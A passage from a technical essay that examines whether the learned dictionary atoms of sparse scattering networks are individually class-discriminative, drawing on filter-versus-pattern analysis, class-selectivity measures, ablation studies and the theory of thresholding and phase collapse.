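| AlexNet, for comparison | | 56.5 | 79.1 |

These accuracies are now out of date, as PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists a vision transformer with a top-5 accuracy of 98.7%, but the comparison between the rows is still relevant. Sparse coding raises top-5 accuracy by almost 16 points with the large classifier and by 29 points with the linear one. The improvement is greater with the linear classifier because it cannot make up for a poor representation by further non-linear processing.

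L contributes little to accuracy, although it contains most of the learned parameters outside the classifier. When Zarka and colleagues removed L or replaced it with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance and ignores the labels, accuracy fell by less than 2 points. It fell by almost 16 points when they removed the sparse coding.

This second ablation is hard to interpret because it removes the atoms and twelve layers of trained non-linear processing along with sparsity. Oyallon and colleagues had earlier put three ordinary learned layers between a scattering transform and a classifier, with no sparse coding, and reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.6%, only 1.4 points below the sparse code. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having some trained non-linear stage between the scattering transform and the classifier. The table also has no row for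 a dictionary trained without labels, so it doesn't show how much the labels improved the atoms.

Zarka, Thiry and colleagues report that the choice between three sparse coding algorithms is not crucial in their slides *Image classification with Scattering Transform and Dictionary learning*. An earlier set, *Image classification with Scattering and Dictionary learning*, notes that the classifier needs retraining after a change of algorithm. With eight layers instead of twelve, accuracy is nearly the same, although the codes are less precise.

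### The argument from the dictionary to the atom

At each position, about 4% of the 2,048 coefficients are non-zero, so roughly 82 atoms are active. The approximation is poor, since β − Dα is about half as long as β. Yet a classifier given only Dα does 14 points better than one given the scattering coefficients. Zarka and colleagues infer that sparse coding removes "clutter", mostly variation within classes. They add that, since Dα is a sum of atoms, each atom can be interpreted as a discriminative feature. They put this more strongly in their conclusion: "Dictionary vectors capture discriminative directions in the scattering space."

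We can set out the argument like this:

1. Training selects the dictionary D to lower the classification loss.
2. The code approximates each β with a small share of the atoms.
3. Replacing β by Dα discards much of the input and nevertheless improves accuracy.
4. Therefore each atom is a discriminative feature.

The premises are well supported, but they are about the dictionary, the code and the sum Dα, whereas the conclusion is about every single atom. Neither the training nor the results give a reason why each atom must be discriminative if the whole is.

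An atom can lower the classification loss by being more active on some classes than on others, or by representing something that all classes share. For example, if grass appears behind many kinds of animal and its texture overlaps with several atoms for fur, an atom for grass would account for the texture and keep the fur atoms from becoming active on it. The weights of the fur atoms would then be more informative, so training would keep the grass atom even if it carried little information about the animal.

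Sparsity doesn't show that individual atoms are discriminative either. Eighty-two active atoms are few compared with 2,048 but not compared with the 256 entries of β, and a combination of 82 weights can carry information that no single weight does. Averaging before the classifier makes the activity less sparse. If each atom were active at 4% of positions, independently of its neighbours, 64% of the atoms would be active somewhere in a block of 25 positions. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but the classifier still receives many active atoms at once.

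It is also unclear how much the classification loss itself favoured a sparse code. Zarka and colleagues write that training learns a relatively large threshold, but in their published settings the threshold starts at 0.05 and cannot fall below that value. Training could therefore raise the threshold to make the codes sparser than at the start, but could not lower it to make them denser.

### What the approximation leaves out

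The success of Dα is the most striking part of the argument, because it suggests that the atoms span what matters for classification and that the rest is noise. But an error of 0.5 overstates how much the approximation discards. Energy is squared length, so the part left out has about a quarter of the energy of β, not "nearly half" as Zarka and colleagues write. Some of the error also comes from sparse coding shrinking the weights of active atoms, which doesn't remove irrelevant variation. If β = D_1 and λ = 0.5, the code is 0.5 and the relative error is 0.5, although Dα points in the same direction as β. The network rescales its output before classification, which can undo much of this shrinkage when it is uniform. We therefore can't infer from a large error how much irrelevant variation the network removed.

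The network computes Dα from β, so Dα cannot contain any information about the class that β lacks. The improvement in accuracy must come from presenting that information in a form that the classifier can use more easily or learn from fewer examples. This is a real benefit of the dictionary, and it is consistent with the view that the approximation suppresses variation within classes, but accuracy alone cannot establish that view.

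In this experiment, the classifier receives the 256 entries of the sum at each position, not the 2,048 weights. Because there are eight times as many atoms as dimensions, different combinations of atoms can produce the same sum and therefore the same input to the classifier. It still reaches 79.3%, only 1.7 points less than with the code, so most of the improvement remains when the identity of the active atoms is no longer directly available. This is good evidence that the dictionary as a whole approximates β in a way useful for classification, but weak evidence about any one atom.

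The two accuracies also come from different dictionaries, because the published instructions call for training a separate network for each version. The approximation and AlexNet are best regarded as roughly equal in accuracy. The slides give 78.3% for the approximation, slightly below AlexNet's 79.1%, and Oyallon and colleagues list AlexNet at 80.1%.

### Two dictionaries with the same accuracy

A small example shows that the premises can all be true while the conclusion is false. Let D_1, …, D_4 be orthogonal atoms in a space of 100 dimensions. Patches from class A are either D_1 + D_3 or D_2 + D_4, and patches from class B are either D_1 + D_4 or D_2 + D_3. All four combinations are equally common, and the other 96 dimensions contain strong noise.

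The sparse code has two active atoms for each patch, and Dα removes the noise. A classifier with a hidden layer can identify the class from the pair of active atoms without error, so the dictionary allows a classification loss of almost zero. The classifier will also learn more easily from Dα than from the noisy input. But every atom is active on exactly half of class A and half of class B, so knowing only that D_1 is active gives no information about the class. The class means coincide, and the Fisher ratio J is zero along every atom.

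Suppose we replace the atoms with the four sums, scaled to length one. With a threshold of 0.5, each patch activates one atom, and each atom belongs to one class. This dictionary is just as accurate as the other, and it perfectly fits the reading of atoms as class features. If the classifier is flexible enough, we cannot tell the two dictionaries apart by their accuracy, so we have to look at the atoms.

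A linear classifier trained with the usual logistic loss does distinguish them. With the first dictionary, some linear rules classify three of the four kinds of patch correctly, but training does not lead to them. Because the class means coincide, the loss is lowest when the classifier ignores the atoms and gives each class a probability of one half. The linear result is therefore the most relevant one in the table for individual atoms, although Zarka and colleagues use it only to show how much the code helps. With 1,000 classes, training would hardly have reached a top-1 accuracy of 51.6% if every atom had the same average activity in all classes, so some atoms must be more active on some classes than on others. It is still unclear how large these differences are, because a linear classifier can add up hundreds of very small ones.

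### Atoms that nobody has looked at

One could settle part of the question by measuring class selectivity, which means recording how often and how strongly each of the 2,048 atoms is active on each of the 1,000 classes. Zarka and colleagues report no such measurement, and none of their four figures shows an atom. They write that the network "opens the possibility" of studying its properties by analysing the dictionary, but they do not pursue that analysis.

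The pictures are missing because, as Zarka and colleagues note in the slides, the atoms lie in the space of scattering coefficients and cannot be displayed like ordinary dictionary atoms. An atom learned from image patches is itself a small image, but here an atom is a list of 256 numbers, each a mixture of wavelet responses without their signs, and there may be no image that produces it. Zarka and colleagues also mention that reconstructing the original image after sparse coding is hard. Oyallon and colleagues had recovered good images from complete scattering coefficients at the same scale by adjusting an image until its coefficients matched, but that method starts from the coefficients of a real image.

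Other kinds of inspection are still possible despite these two obstacles. One could show the patches on which an atom is most active, or remove an atom and record which classes lose accuracy. One could also analyze weights within the scattering space, as Oyallon and colleagues did for the first of their three learned layers. Because the scattering channels are ordered by orientation, they could decompose the layer's weights into components that vary slowly or quickly with the angle. Most of the energy was in the slow components, which suggests that the layer builds invariance to local rotations. They then set 80% of the weights in this decomposition to zero without retraining, and accuracy fell by only 2 points. This analysis describes a whole layer and doesn't address classes, but it goes further than anything Zarka and colleagues report about their dictionary.

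In the follow-up, *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka and colleagues learned a separate set of vectors at each scale and cut the top-5 error to 10.7%, slightly better than the widely used network ResNet-18. They left the question open, naming the mathematical properties of these vectors as a major unsolved issue.

### When detectors and atoms differ

In the network described so far, each atom has two roles. The algorithm compares it with the residual to decide how active it should be, and then subtracts it from the residual in proportion to its weight. Zarka and colleagues also trained a version that separates these roles. A second matrix W contains a detector direction for each atom, and the update becomes

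α_n = max(α_{n−1} + Wᵀ(β − Dα_{n−1}) − λ_n, 0).

Earlier methods introduced a matrix like W to reach the sparse code in fewer steps. Here the classification loss determines both W and D. The only direct link between a detector W_m and its atom D_m is that their inner product must have absolute value 1.

Top-5 accuracy rises from 81.0% to 83.7% and top-1 accuracy from 59.2% to 62.8%. But the network's output no longer approximately minimises the sparse coding objective, so it is not the sparse code of β in the dictionary D. It may still contain many zeros, because every layer sets negative values to zero. Zarka and colleagues regard this version as not mathematically understood and return to W = D for the rest of their analysis.

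Using a detector W_m that differs from the atom D_m makes it harder to read D_m as the feature that α(m) measures. Suppose D_m = (1, 0) and W_m = (1, 5). Their inner product is 1, as required, but the angle between them is about 79 degrees. The input (0, 1) has an inner product of 0 with the atom and 5 with the detector, so the unit can respond strongly to an input that contains nothing of the atom. D_m therefore explains very little about what activates this unit. For a given input, activity in the first layer depends only on W and the threshold, because the code starts at zero.

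Losing the sparse coding objective matters just as much. With W = D, a zero weight at the optimum means that adding the atom would not reduce the reconstruction error by more than it increased the penalty. With a free W, D is just one of two weight matrices in a twelve-layer network, and this guarantee no longer holds. Dα need not approximate β, and the weights need not describe what β consists of.

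The units of the freer network could well be more class-selective, since its predictions are better, but confirming this would require examining their activity and their effect on the classifier. Part of the gain may also come from the extra 0.5 million learned parameters in W. The comparison does establish that the classification loss does not by itself favour atoms that serve as both detectors and building blocks. When W was not tied to D, the trained network no longer computed a sparse code, and its predictions improved. The condition W = D keeps the atoms interpretable as parts of β, but it lowers top-5 accuracy by 2.7 points.

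The earlier slides report a top-5 accuracy of about 86% for a learned encoder whose output is not guaranteed to be close to the sparse code. They end with the question of what such an encoder contains.

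## What makes a single atom class-discriminative: its direction, its activity and its effect

Once an atom and its detector can differ, "the direction of a feature" no longer has a single meaning. In a network that classifies images from a sparse code, the phrase can stand for any of these:

- the atom D_m, which the approximation Dα gains for each unit of the weight α(m);
- the detector direction, with which the network compares its input to set α(m);
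- the classifier's weights on α(m), one number per class;
- the change in the class scores when an experimenter removes the atom.

The atom and the detector are vectors in the same space as the representation β, while the other two are lists with one entry per class. Let u_m denote the classifier's weights on α(m). If the classifier is linear and the rest of the code stays the same, removing atom m subtracts α(m)u_m from the class scores. An atom's effect therefore depends on its activity as well as on the classifier. Large weights make little difference if the atom is rarely active. Weights that are the same for every class don't affect the predicted probabilities, because they shift all the scores equally.

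However, the other coefficients may change if the code is recomputed without the atom. Suppose the two atoms with inner product 0.8 both have a weight of 1 for the class "dog", and the input β = D_1 has the code (0.9, 0). Setting α(1) to zero lowers the dog score by 0.9. Deleting D_1 from the dictionary and recomputing the code lowers it by only 0.2, because D_2 becomes active with a coefficient of 0.7. The first drop is D_1's contribution to the score in the original code, and the second is the part of that contribution that the remaining atoms don't replace.

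### Patterns and filters

Neuroscientists faced a similar ambiguity when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where the brain activity was. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a pattern, the direction in which a signal shows up in the data, from a filter, the weight vector that extracts the signal.

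Their simplest example has two sensors:

x1 = s + d, x2 = d.

Here s is the signal that differs between the classes, and d is noise that reaches both sensors, such as a heartbeat. Subtracting x2 from x1 recovers s exactly, so the best classifier weights are (1, −1). But s affects only x1, so the signal lies along (1, 0). Someone who read the weights as a map of the signal would place it at both sensors, although the second records only noise. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut may remove the wrong tissue.

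The Fisher ratio J, used to judge whether a direction is class-discriminative, measures how well that direction works as a filter. Suppose s is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and d has variance 4. J is 0.25 along the pattern (1, 0), but it has no upper limit along the filter (1, −1), because the filter removes all the noise. A direction with a large J is a good detector, but not necessarily a good building block for the data.

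A classifier can even give the larger weight to a channel with no signal. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second has 0.04. The optimal linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first.

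For a single filter w, we can recover the pattern from the covariance matrix Σ of the data:

a = Σw / Var(wᵀx).

In the two-sensor example with the variances above, Σ has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), so Σw = (1, 0). The extracted signal has variance 1, so the formula gives the pattern (1, 0). If the channels are uncorrelated, Σ only rescales each weight by the variance of its channel, so the pattern has the same zeros and signs as the filter. If the variances are also equal, every filter is proportional to its pattern.

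### Concept directions in image classifiers

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction between filters and patterns to concept activation vectors. These are directions in a network's activations that stand for a concept people can name, such as a plaster next to a mole in a photograph of skin. The usual method trains a linear classifier to tell images with the concept from images without it, and takes the classifier's weight vector, which is a filter, as the concept's direction. Pahde and colleagues propose using the pattern instead. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the difference between the mean activations of images with the concept and images without it.

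The true direction is known from how the activations change between paired images that differ only in the concept, for example because a timestamp was inserted into one of them. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, and on three sets of images, the patterns were closer than the filters to this direction. The filters, however, were better at detecting whether the concept was present.

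The choice between pattern and filter also affects conclusions about what a classifier uses. A common test checks whether a class score rises when the activations move along the concept's direction. In a two-dimensional example, Pahde and colleagues give the classifier the weights (1, −1) and let the concept lie along (1, 1), so the concept cannot influence the score. The test correctly gives zero when the pattern is used as the direction, but with the filter the result depends on the direction of unrelated noise and can show an influence that does not exist.

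The advantage of patterns over filters varied across real networks. Pahde and colleagues let networks learn to rely on the inserted timestamps, then retrained them with a penalty on sensitivity along the estimated direction. In VGG16, the share of the network's evidence that came from the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern and to 54% with the best filter. In two other networks, no method lowered this share by more than 3 percentage points. Pahde and colleagues recommend filters for detecting a concept and patterns for changing it or measuring its influence.

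### What the atom is compared with

An atom in a dictionary acts as a pattern because it adds its own direction to the approximation. In the scattering network with W = D, the atom is also its own detector. After the first layer, the network compares D_m with the residual, which depends on every other active atom, so α(m) is not a direct measure of how much the input resembles D_m.

In the two-sensor example, let the signal s be 1 in class A and 0 in class B, and let the noise d vary between 1 and 5. A natural dictionary has the atom D_1 = (1, 0) for the signal and the atom D_2 = (0.71, 0.71) for the noise. The correlation of the input with D_1 is s + d, which ranges from 2 to 6 in class A and from 1 to 5 in class B, so it separates the classes badly. The sparse code with λ = 0.1 separates them perfectly because D_2 accounts for the noise and leaves only the signal for D_1. The coefficient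 α(1) is about 0.94 for every input from class A and 0 for every input from class B.

For a given set S of active atoms, α(m) is a linear function of the input minus a constant. Its weights, which act as the filter for atom m, are the row for m of the matrix (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀ. Up to scale, that row is the part of D_m that is orthogonal to all the other active atoms. For D_1, it is (1, −1) when D_2 is also active and (1, 0) when D_1 is active alone. Each atom's filter therefore changes with the combination of active atoms. In the scattering network, it depends on about 81 other atoms at each position.

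So an atom's direction can mislead us about whether the atom separates classes. D_1 has a poor Fisher ratio in this example but an ideal coefficient. Another atom may point in a highly discriminative direction but have a useless coefficient, because a neighbour with a similar direction is active in its place. We have to look at an atom's activity over many inputs to find out whether it separates classes.

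### A thousand classes in 256 dimensions

Zarka and colleagues write that training optimises the atoms to "preserve discriminative directions between classes". One precise test is whether an atom lies in the discriminative subspace, the span of the class means after the overall mean is subtracted. This condition is demanding when there are few classes. The ten class means of MNIST span at most nine dimensions, because they add up to zero, while the images have 784 pixels. A random direction would have only about 1% of its squared length in that subspace.

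The means of ImageNet's 1,000 classes could span up to 999 dimensions, and β has only 256 entries at each position, so the means could span all 256 dimensions. If they do, every direction lies in the discriminative subspace, meaning that at least two classes have different means along it. The condition then excludes no atom, not even one drawn at random, so tests with random atoms are a useful baseline.

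A few of the 256 dimensions may contain most of the separation between classes, and J can differ greatly from one direction to the next. "Discriminative" is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim that an atom is discriminative needs a number and something to compare it with.

### Measures of selectivity and effect

The most common measure of class selectivity comes from neuroscience. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it for the units of neural networks, and it applies to atoms without change:

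selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the mean activity on the class that activates the atom most, and μ_rest is the mean activity on all the other classes. The index is 0 if the atom is equally active on all classes and 1 if it is active on only one. An atom with a mean activity of 0.3 on Siamese cats and 0.1 on everything else has an index of 0.5.

Because the index uses only averages, it can rank a less informative atom above a more informative one. Suppose one atom is active on 1% of the images of a single class out of 1,000 and on no other images. Its index is 1, although it is inactive on 99% of that class and carries only about 0.0001 bits of information about the class of an image. Another atom is always active, at a constant level, on half of the classes and never on the other half. Its index is only about 0.33, but it carries a full bit. Mutual information,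 which measures how much the activity reduces uncertainty about the class, correctly ranks the second atom higher. The two measures also diverged in trained networks, where Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, lowered the selectivity index of units but raised their mutual information with the class. Another option is the Fisher ratio of the coefficient α(m), which is computed like J but from the atom's activity. Unlike the index, it accounts for the spread within classes.

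Measuring a component's effect starts with ablation, which means removing the component from a trained network and observing what changes. One can record the change in the correct class's score, or in the margin between that score and the highest score of any other class. Both are sensitive to small effects. Accuracy changes only if some prediction changes, and averaging it over all classes can hide a large effect on a few of them.

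Removing an atom's activity also requires choosing a value to replace it. Morcos and colleagues found that setting a unit to its average did more damage than setting it to zero. For an atom in a sparse code, zero is the more natural replacement because the atom's activity is already zero on most inputs.

### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues asked whether the most selective units are also the most important. They removed the units of three image classifiers one at a time and measured how much the loss on the test images rose. In a small network for MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and this effect was 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Mutual information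 gave similar results when used in place of selectivity. They concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading, and that such units might even harm performance.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the drop in accuracy over all classes is the wrong measure of a specialised unit's effect. They removed single units from a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. When all classes have the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the drops for each class, so a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes adds only 0.06 points to it.

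Zhou and colleagues therefore measure the largest drop in accuracy on any single class when a unit is removed. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units caused a drop of over 10 points on some class, while no unit lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Selectivity predicted the overall loss poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but predicted the largest drop well. Picking the worst of 365 classes inflates the drops somewhat, since a few predictions may change almost at random. With 200 test images per class, these random changes can hardly explain the biggest drops, such as 50 points on waterfalls after removing a unit that responds to waterfalls. The affected classes also fit what the units respond to.

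So the two results are compatible, and the class-level effect is the relevant one for deciding whether an atom is class-discriminative. An atom whose removal affects the classification of three dog breeds is a class feature, even if average accuracy barely changes.

Ablating single units can give misleading results when units are redundant, as Leavitt and Morcos point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). If two units carry the same information, removing either may change nothing, while removing both would do serious damage. They add that ablation shows only how a finished network depends on its units, not whether the network needed selective units in the first place. To test this, they added a term to the training loss that controls how selective the units become. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results show that networks do not need to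 learn class selectivity and sometimes work worse if they do. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selectivity matters during the first epochs of training.

If training experiments of this kind can produce networks that classify well with unselective units, then high accuracy is no evidence that a network's units are selective. The experiments do not show whether an ordinary network uses a particular selective unit, and ablation is a better test of that. All of this work also concerns units, whose directions the architecture fixes in advance. Atoms can take any direction, so they might be more selective, or more important, than units.

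### Ten features for names

Two studies from 2026 removed single atoms of sparse autoencoders. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences in which one person gives something to another. After "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", the correct next word is "Mary". The names serve as the classes. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 atoms on the model's activations for 2,000 such prompts and found atoms that are highly active when a particular name is the correct answer and barely active when that name belongs to the giver.

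For each of the ten most selective atoms, the table gives the ratio between these two mean activities. It also gives the effect of removing the atom, measured as the drop in the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. This preference is the difference between the two names' scores and averages about 3.7 before any removal.

| Name | Dan | Mary | Tom | David | Carol | James | Jane | Adam | Eve | Sid |
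|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity ratio | 5.3 | 8.8 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 13.9 | 14.2 | 18.8 | 80.2 | 165.2 | 321.5 |
| Effect of removal | 0.41 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The correlation between selectivity and causal effect is −0.56, and Munigety concludes that the most selective atoms tend to have smaller causal effects. Ten atoms are too few to establish this, because the 95% confidence interval, about −0.88 to +0.10, includes zero. Munigety also writes that the three most selective atoms have the three smallest effects, but the atom for Dan, the least selective, has a smaller effect than the one for Adam.

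The result depends heavily on two atoms and on the scale. Without the atoms for Sid and Eve, the correlation is −0.24. A ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero, so the difference between 165 and 321 may reflect a tiny difference in activity. We can convert the ratios to the scale of the selectivity index by dividing the difference of the two means by their sum. The atoms for Eve and Sid then score 0.988 and 0.994, and the correlation over all ten atoms shrinks to −0.27.

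The effects are uncertain too. In a later experiment, Munigety measured some of them again on the original kind of prompt and obtained 0.85 for Sid instead of 0.34. The effects in this second round were larger on average, so the values are not strictly comparable, but substituting this one value would reduce the correlation to −0.09. And since all ten atoms were chosen for their high selectivity, they provide little evidence about how selectivity and effect are related in the dictionary as a whole.

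The study's other results are firmer. Removing an atom lowered the model's preference for that atom's name and had almost no effect on other prompts, so the effects are specific. They are also small. With 15 of the selective atoms removed at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98% of the prompts, which Munigety attributes to redundant pathways. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the atoms remained strongly active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. This comparison uses the same ten atoms in both conditions, so it doesn't depend on a correlation across atoms, and it shows that an atom can stay selective but lose much of its influence.

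### Eight features for aircraft

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on an image classifier, a setting closer to that of the scattering network's atoms. The classifier distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 atoms on the classifier's last layer of image features, which has 768 channels at each of 49 positions, and picked eight atoms that people could describe, such as one for the struts between the wings of biplanes. Sharma measured an atom's selectivity as the share of its 50 most strongly activating image patches that come from the same family. This share ranged from 36% to 100%.

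Removing an atom at all 49 positions lowered the score of the correct class by 0.098 on average, while removing a random atom lowered it by almost nothing. No prediction changed. Removing the atom only at its most active position lowered the score by 0.007. We would expect a small drop here because the classifier averages over all positions before computing the scores.

Blurring the image had a far greater effect than removing the atom. When Sharma blurred the patch where the atom was most active, together with the surrounding patches, the score fell by 4.5 and 22% of the predictions changed. Blurring a random region of the same image lowered the score by 1.1 and changed 4.5% of the predictions. Blurring removes everything visible in that part of the picture and so affects many atoms at once, which means the difference can't be attributed to this atom. The blurring result shows that the atom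 is active in places that matter to the classifier, while removing the atom shows that little of the evidence there depends on it alone.

Across the eight atoms, the share of top patches that come from the top family has a correlation of about +0.64 with the effect on the score, whereas the correlation in GPT-2 was negative. Neither result is conclusive, because the 95% confidence interval here runs from about −0.11 to +0.93 and the one for GPT-2 also includes zero. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures. Effects vary even among equally selective atoms. For three atoms, all 50 top patches come from a single family, and removing each atom lowers the score by 0.073, 0.151 and 0.237 respectively. Sharma chose atoms that were varied and easy to describe, and tested each only on the patches that activate it most, so the averages may not hold for the other 8,184 atoms or for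 ordinary images.

Neither study can establish how selectivity and effect are related, but a test with about 85 atoms would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. With all 2,048 atoms of the scattering network, the margin of error on the correlation would be about 0.04 if the atoms were independent. That network is also easier to test than an autoencoder because its classifier receives only the code, so setting a coefficient to zero removes everything the classifier gets from that atom and introduces no reconstruction error. For each atom, the experiment would record the coefficient's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy on any class when the atom is removed, once with the other coefficients held fixed and once after recoding without the atom.

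## What sparsity contributes: removing variation within classes

Zarka, Mallat and colleagues argue that their sparse scattering network is accurate because the sparse code removes variation within classes. If so, the dictionary as a whole has a clear purpose in classification, whatever its individual atoms represent. Theory partly supports this account, but later experiments involving Zarka and Mallat suggest that much of the benefit comes instead from the code discarding signs.

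Sparse coding is at most one of several ways to remove variation within classes. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that an ordinary deep classifier, with no sparse code, also does this if training continues after it has stopped making errors on its training data. The last-layer activations of each class converge toward the class mean until almost no variation remains.

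### How thresholding concentrates a class

A linear classifier gets better if the class means move apart or if each class shrinks around its mean. In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka and colleagues call these two changes separation and concentration, and show that soft-thresholding can produce concentration.

Suppose β has 100 entries and the atoms are the 100 coordinate axes. Each input has a single entry of 10 and zeros elsewhere, plus independent noise with standard deviation 1 in every entry. In class A the large entry is one of the first 50, and in class B it is one of the last 50. The best linear classifier adds up the first 50 entries and subtracts the last 50. The noise from all 100 entries gives this sum a standard deviation of 10, as large as the signal, so the classifier is wrong on 16% of inputs.

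Soft-thresholding with λ = 3 sets almost all the pure-noise entries to zero and lowers the large entry to about 7. The standard deviation of the sum drops to about 1, and errors practically disappear. Along the classifier's direction, the Fisher ratio J rises from 1 to about 47. A linear classifier could not do this alone because it uses the same weights for every input, whereas thresholding selects the entry with the signal separately for each input.

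### The concentration theorem

Zarka and colleagues prove a general version of this effect. They assume that each class c is a mixture of Gaussian clouds:

p_c = Σ_k π_{c,k} N(μ_{c,k}, σ² Id).

The centres μ_{c,k} can represent different kinds of class member, such as a dog seen from the front or from the side, and π_{c,k} is the share of class c that belongs to kind k. The noise has variance σ² in each of the d dimensions. Let F be a matrix whose rows form an orthonormal basis. The operation computes the coefficients Fx, soft-thresholds them and rebuilds the vector with Fᵀ.

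The crucial assumption is that the centres are sparse in this basis. If we sort the coefficients of a centre by size, the r-th largest must shrink like r^(−a) for some a > 1/2. With the threshold λ = σ√(2 log d), the theorem then compares the total variance within classes before and after the operation:

before: Tr(Σ_W) = Tr(Σ_M) + σ²d

after: Tr(Σ_W) ≤ 2 Tr(Σ_M) + O(σ^(2−1/a) log d)

Here Σ_M describes how the centres of a class scatter around the class mean, averaged over the classes. Thresholding moves each class mean by a squared distance that is also O(σ^(2−1/a) log d), so it removes most of the noise and moves the means only a little. For a = 1, σ = 0.1 and d = 10,000, the noise term is 100 before thresholding. Afterwards it is of the order of σ log d ≈ 0.92, multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify.

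The proof works by counting the coefficients of a centre that are larger than σ. There are only about σ^(−1/a) of them, and each keeps noise of variance σ², so their total noise is about σ^(2−1/a). Coefficients smaller than σ are lost in the noise, but discarding them adds little error because they are small. The factor log d arises because we don't know in advance which coefficients are large.

Thresholding removes noise that is equally strong in all directions, but the theorem's bound does not guarantee that it reduces Σ_M, the variation between different kinds of dog. Zarka and colleagues also note that the bounds do not prove how much the Fisher ratio increases. If every class had a single centre, the best linear classifier would be the best possible classifier, so thresholding could help only by making that classifier easier to learn from limited data.

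The theorem's assumption about F does not involve class labels. Any basis in which the centres of all the classes are sparse satisfies it, including one whose vectors every class uses equally often. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a dictionary as a whole can remove variation within classes, but it gives no reason to expect a single atom to be associated with a particular class.

### Thresholding between scattering layers

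Zarka and colleagues built the theorem's operation into a deep network. At each scale, fixed wavelets followed by a rectifier separate the class means, and a learned projection P combines the channels. A learned frame F, which is like a basis but can have more vectors than dimensions, then computes a longer list of coefficients. A non-linearity thresholds these coefficients, and Fᵀ maps the result back to the original number of channels. Training keeps FᵀF very close to the identity.

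The table compares networks with and without this thresholding step. The thresholded rectifier, max(u − λ, 0), is the one-sided version for non-negative codes. The ResNets are standard deep networks with 18 layers for ImageNet and 20 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | ImageNet top-1 error | Fisher ratio | CIFAR-10 error | Fisher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering | 73.0% | 2.0 | 27.7% | 12 |
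| With learned projections | 42.3% | 18 | 12.8% | 20 |
| Plus soft-thresholding | 31.4% | 51 | 8.0% | 43 |
| Plus thresholded rectifier | 29.7% | 44 | 7.6% | 41 |
| ResNet | 30.2% | | 8.8% | |

The thresholding step improves results on ImageNet, but it also adds six layers and 3.6 million parameters. The added linear maps can't produce the improvement without the non-linearity, because FᵀF is the identity and the step would leave its input unchanged if the soft-thresholding threshold were zero. The comparison doesn't show whether another non-linearity in the same place would have worked as well.

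The Fisher ratio is only a rough guide to accuracy here, since soft-thresholding gives both the higher ratio and the higher error on both collections. Still, as the theory predicts, all four thresholding steps of the rectifier version increased the ratio on the CIFAR-10 training images, from 11 to 13, 11 to 15, 15 to 22 and 25 to 40. The wavelet steps between them had mixed effects.

### Phase collapse without thresholds

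Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021) challenged this account in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*. They describe the image with complex wavelets, each of which combines two real wavelets whose ripples are offset by a quarter of a period. Each wavelet's response is a complex number z = |z|e^(iφ). Its modulus |z| measures how strongly the image matches the wavelet's scale and orientation, and its phase φ depends on the position of the matching pattern's ripples.

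If the image shifts slightly, the phase of its wavelet response changes but the modulus stays nearly the same. A shift by τ approximately multiplies the response by e^(−iξ·τ), where ξ is the wavelet's central frequency. The error is at most the product of the wavelet's bandwidth, the length of the shift and the norm of the image. Taking the modulus removes this phase factor, which Guth and colleagues call a phase collapse.

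One network repeatedly combines channels with learned weights, applies fixed wavelets and takes the modulus, with no thresholds and no biases in its hidden layers. Its top-1 error on ImageNet is 35.9%. Adding skip connections, which pass on the complex responses together with their moduli, lowers the error to 30.1%, compared with 30.2% for ResNet-18. A network can therefore match ResNet-18's accuracy without any sparsifying step.

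Guth and colleagues then replaced the modulus with soft-thresholding, which shrinks |z| but keeps the phase. The network learned a threshold for each layer and channel. On CIFAR-10, the error rose from 11.7% to 36.7% without skip connections and from 7.7% to 22.5% with them. Without skip connections, the thresholding network did worse than the fixed scattering transform, which had an error of 27.7%, even though only the thresholding network could learn how to combine channels. Three other non-linearities that preserve the phase also did worse than the modulus, with errors of 38.5% to 40.7% without skip connections and 17.0% to 19.5% with them.

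The fixed wavelets do not explain this result. A ResNet-18 learns its spatial filters, and without biases its top-1 error on ImageNet was 32.6% with ordinary rectifiers, 35.3% with absolute values and 50.0% with soft-thresholding. Taking absolute values discards the sign of a real number, just as the modulus discards the phase of a complex one.

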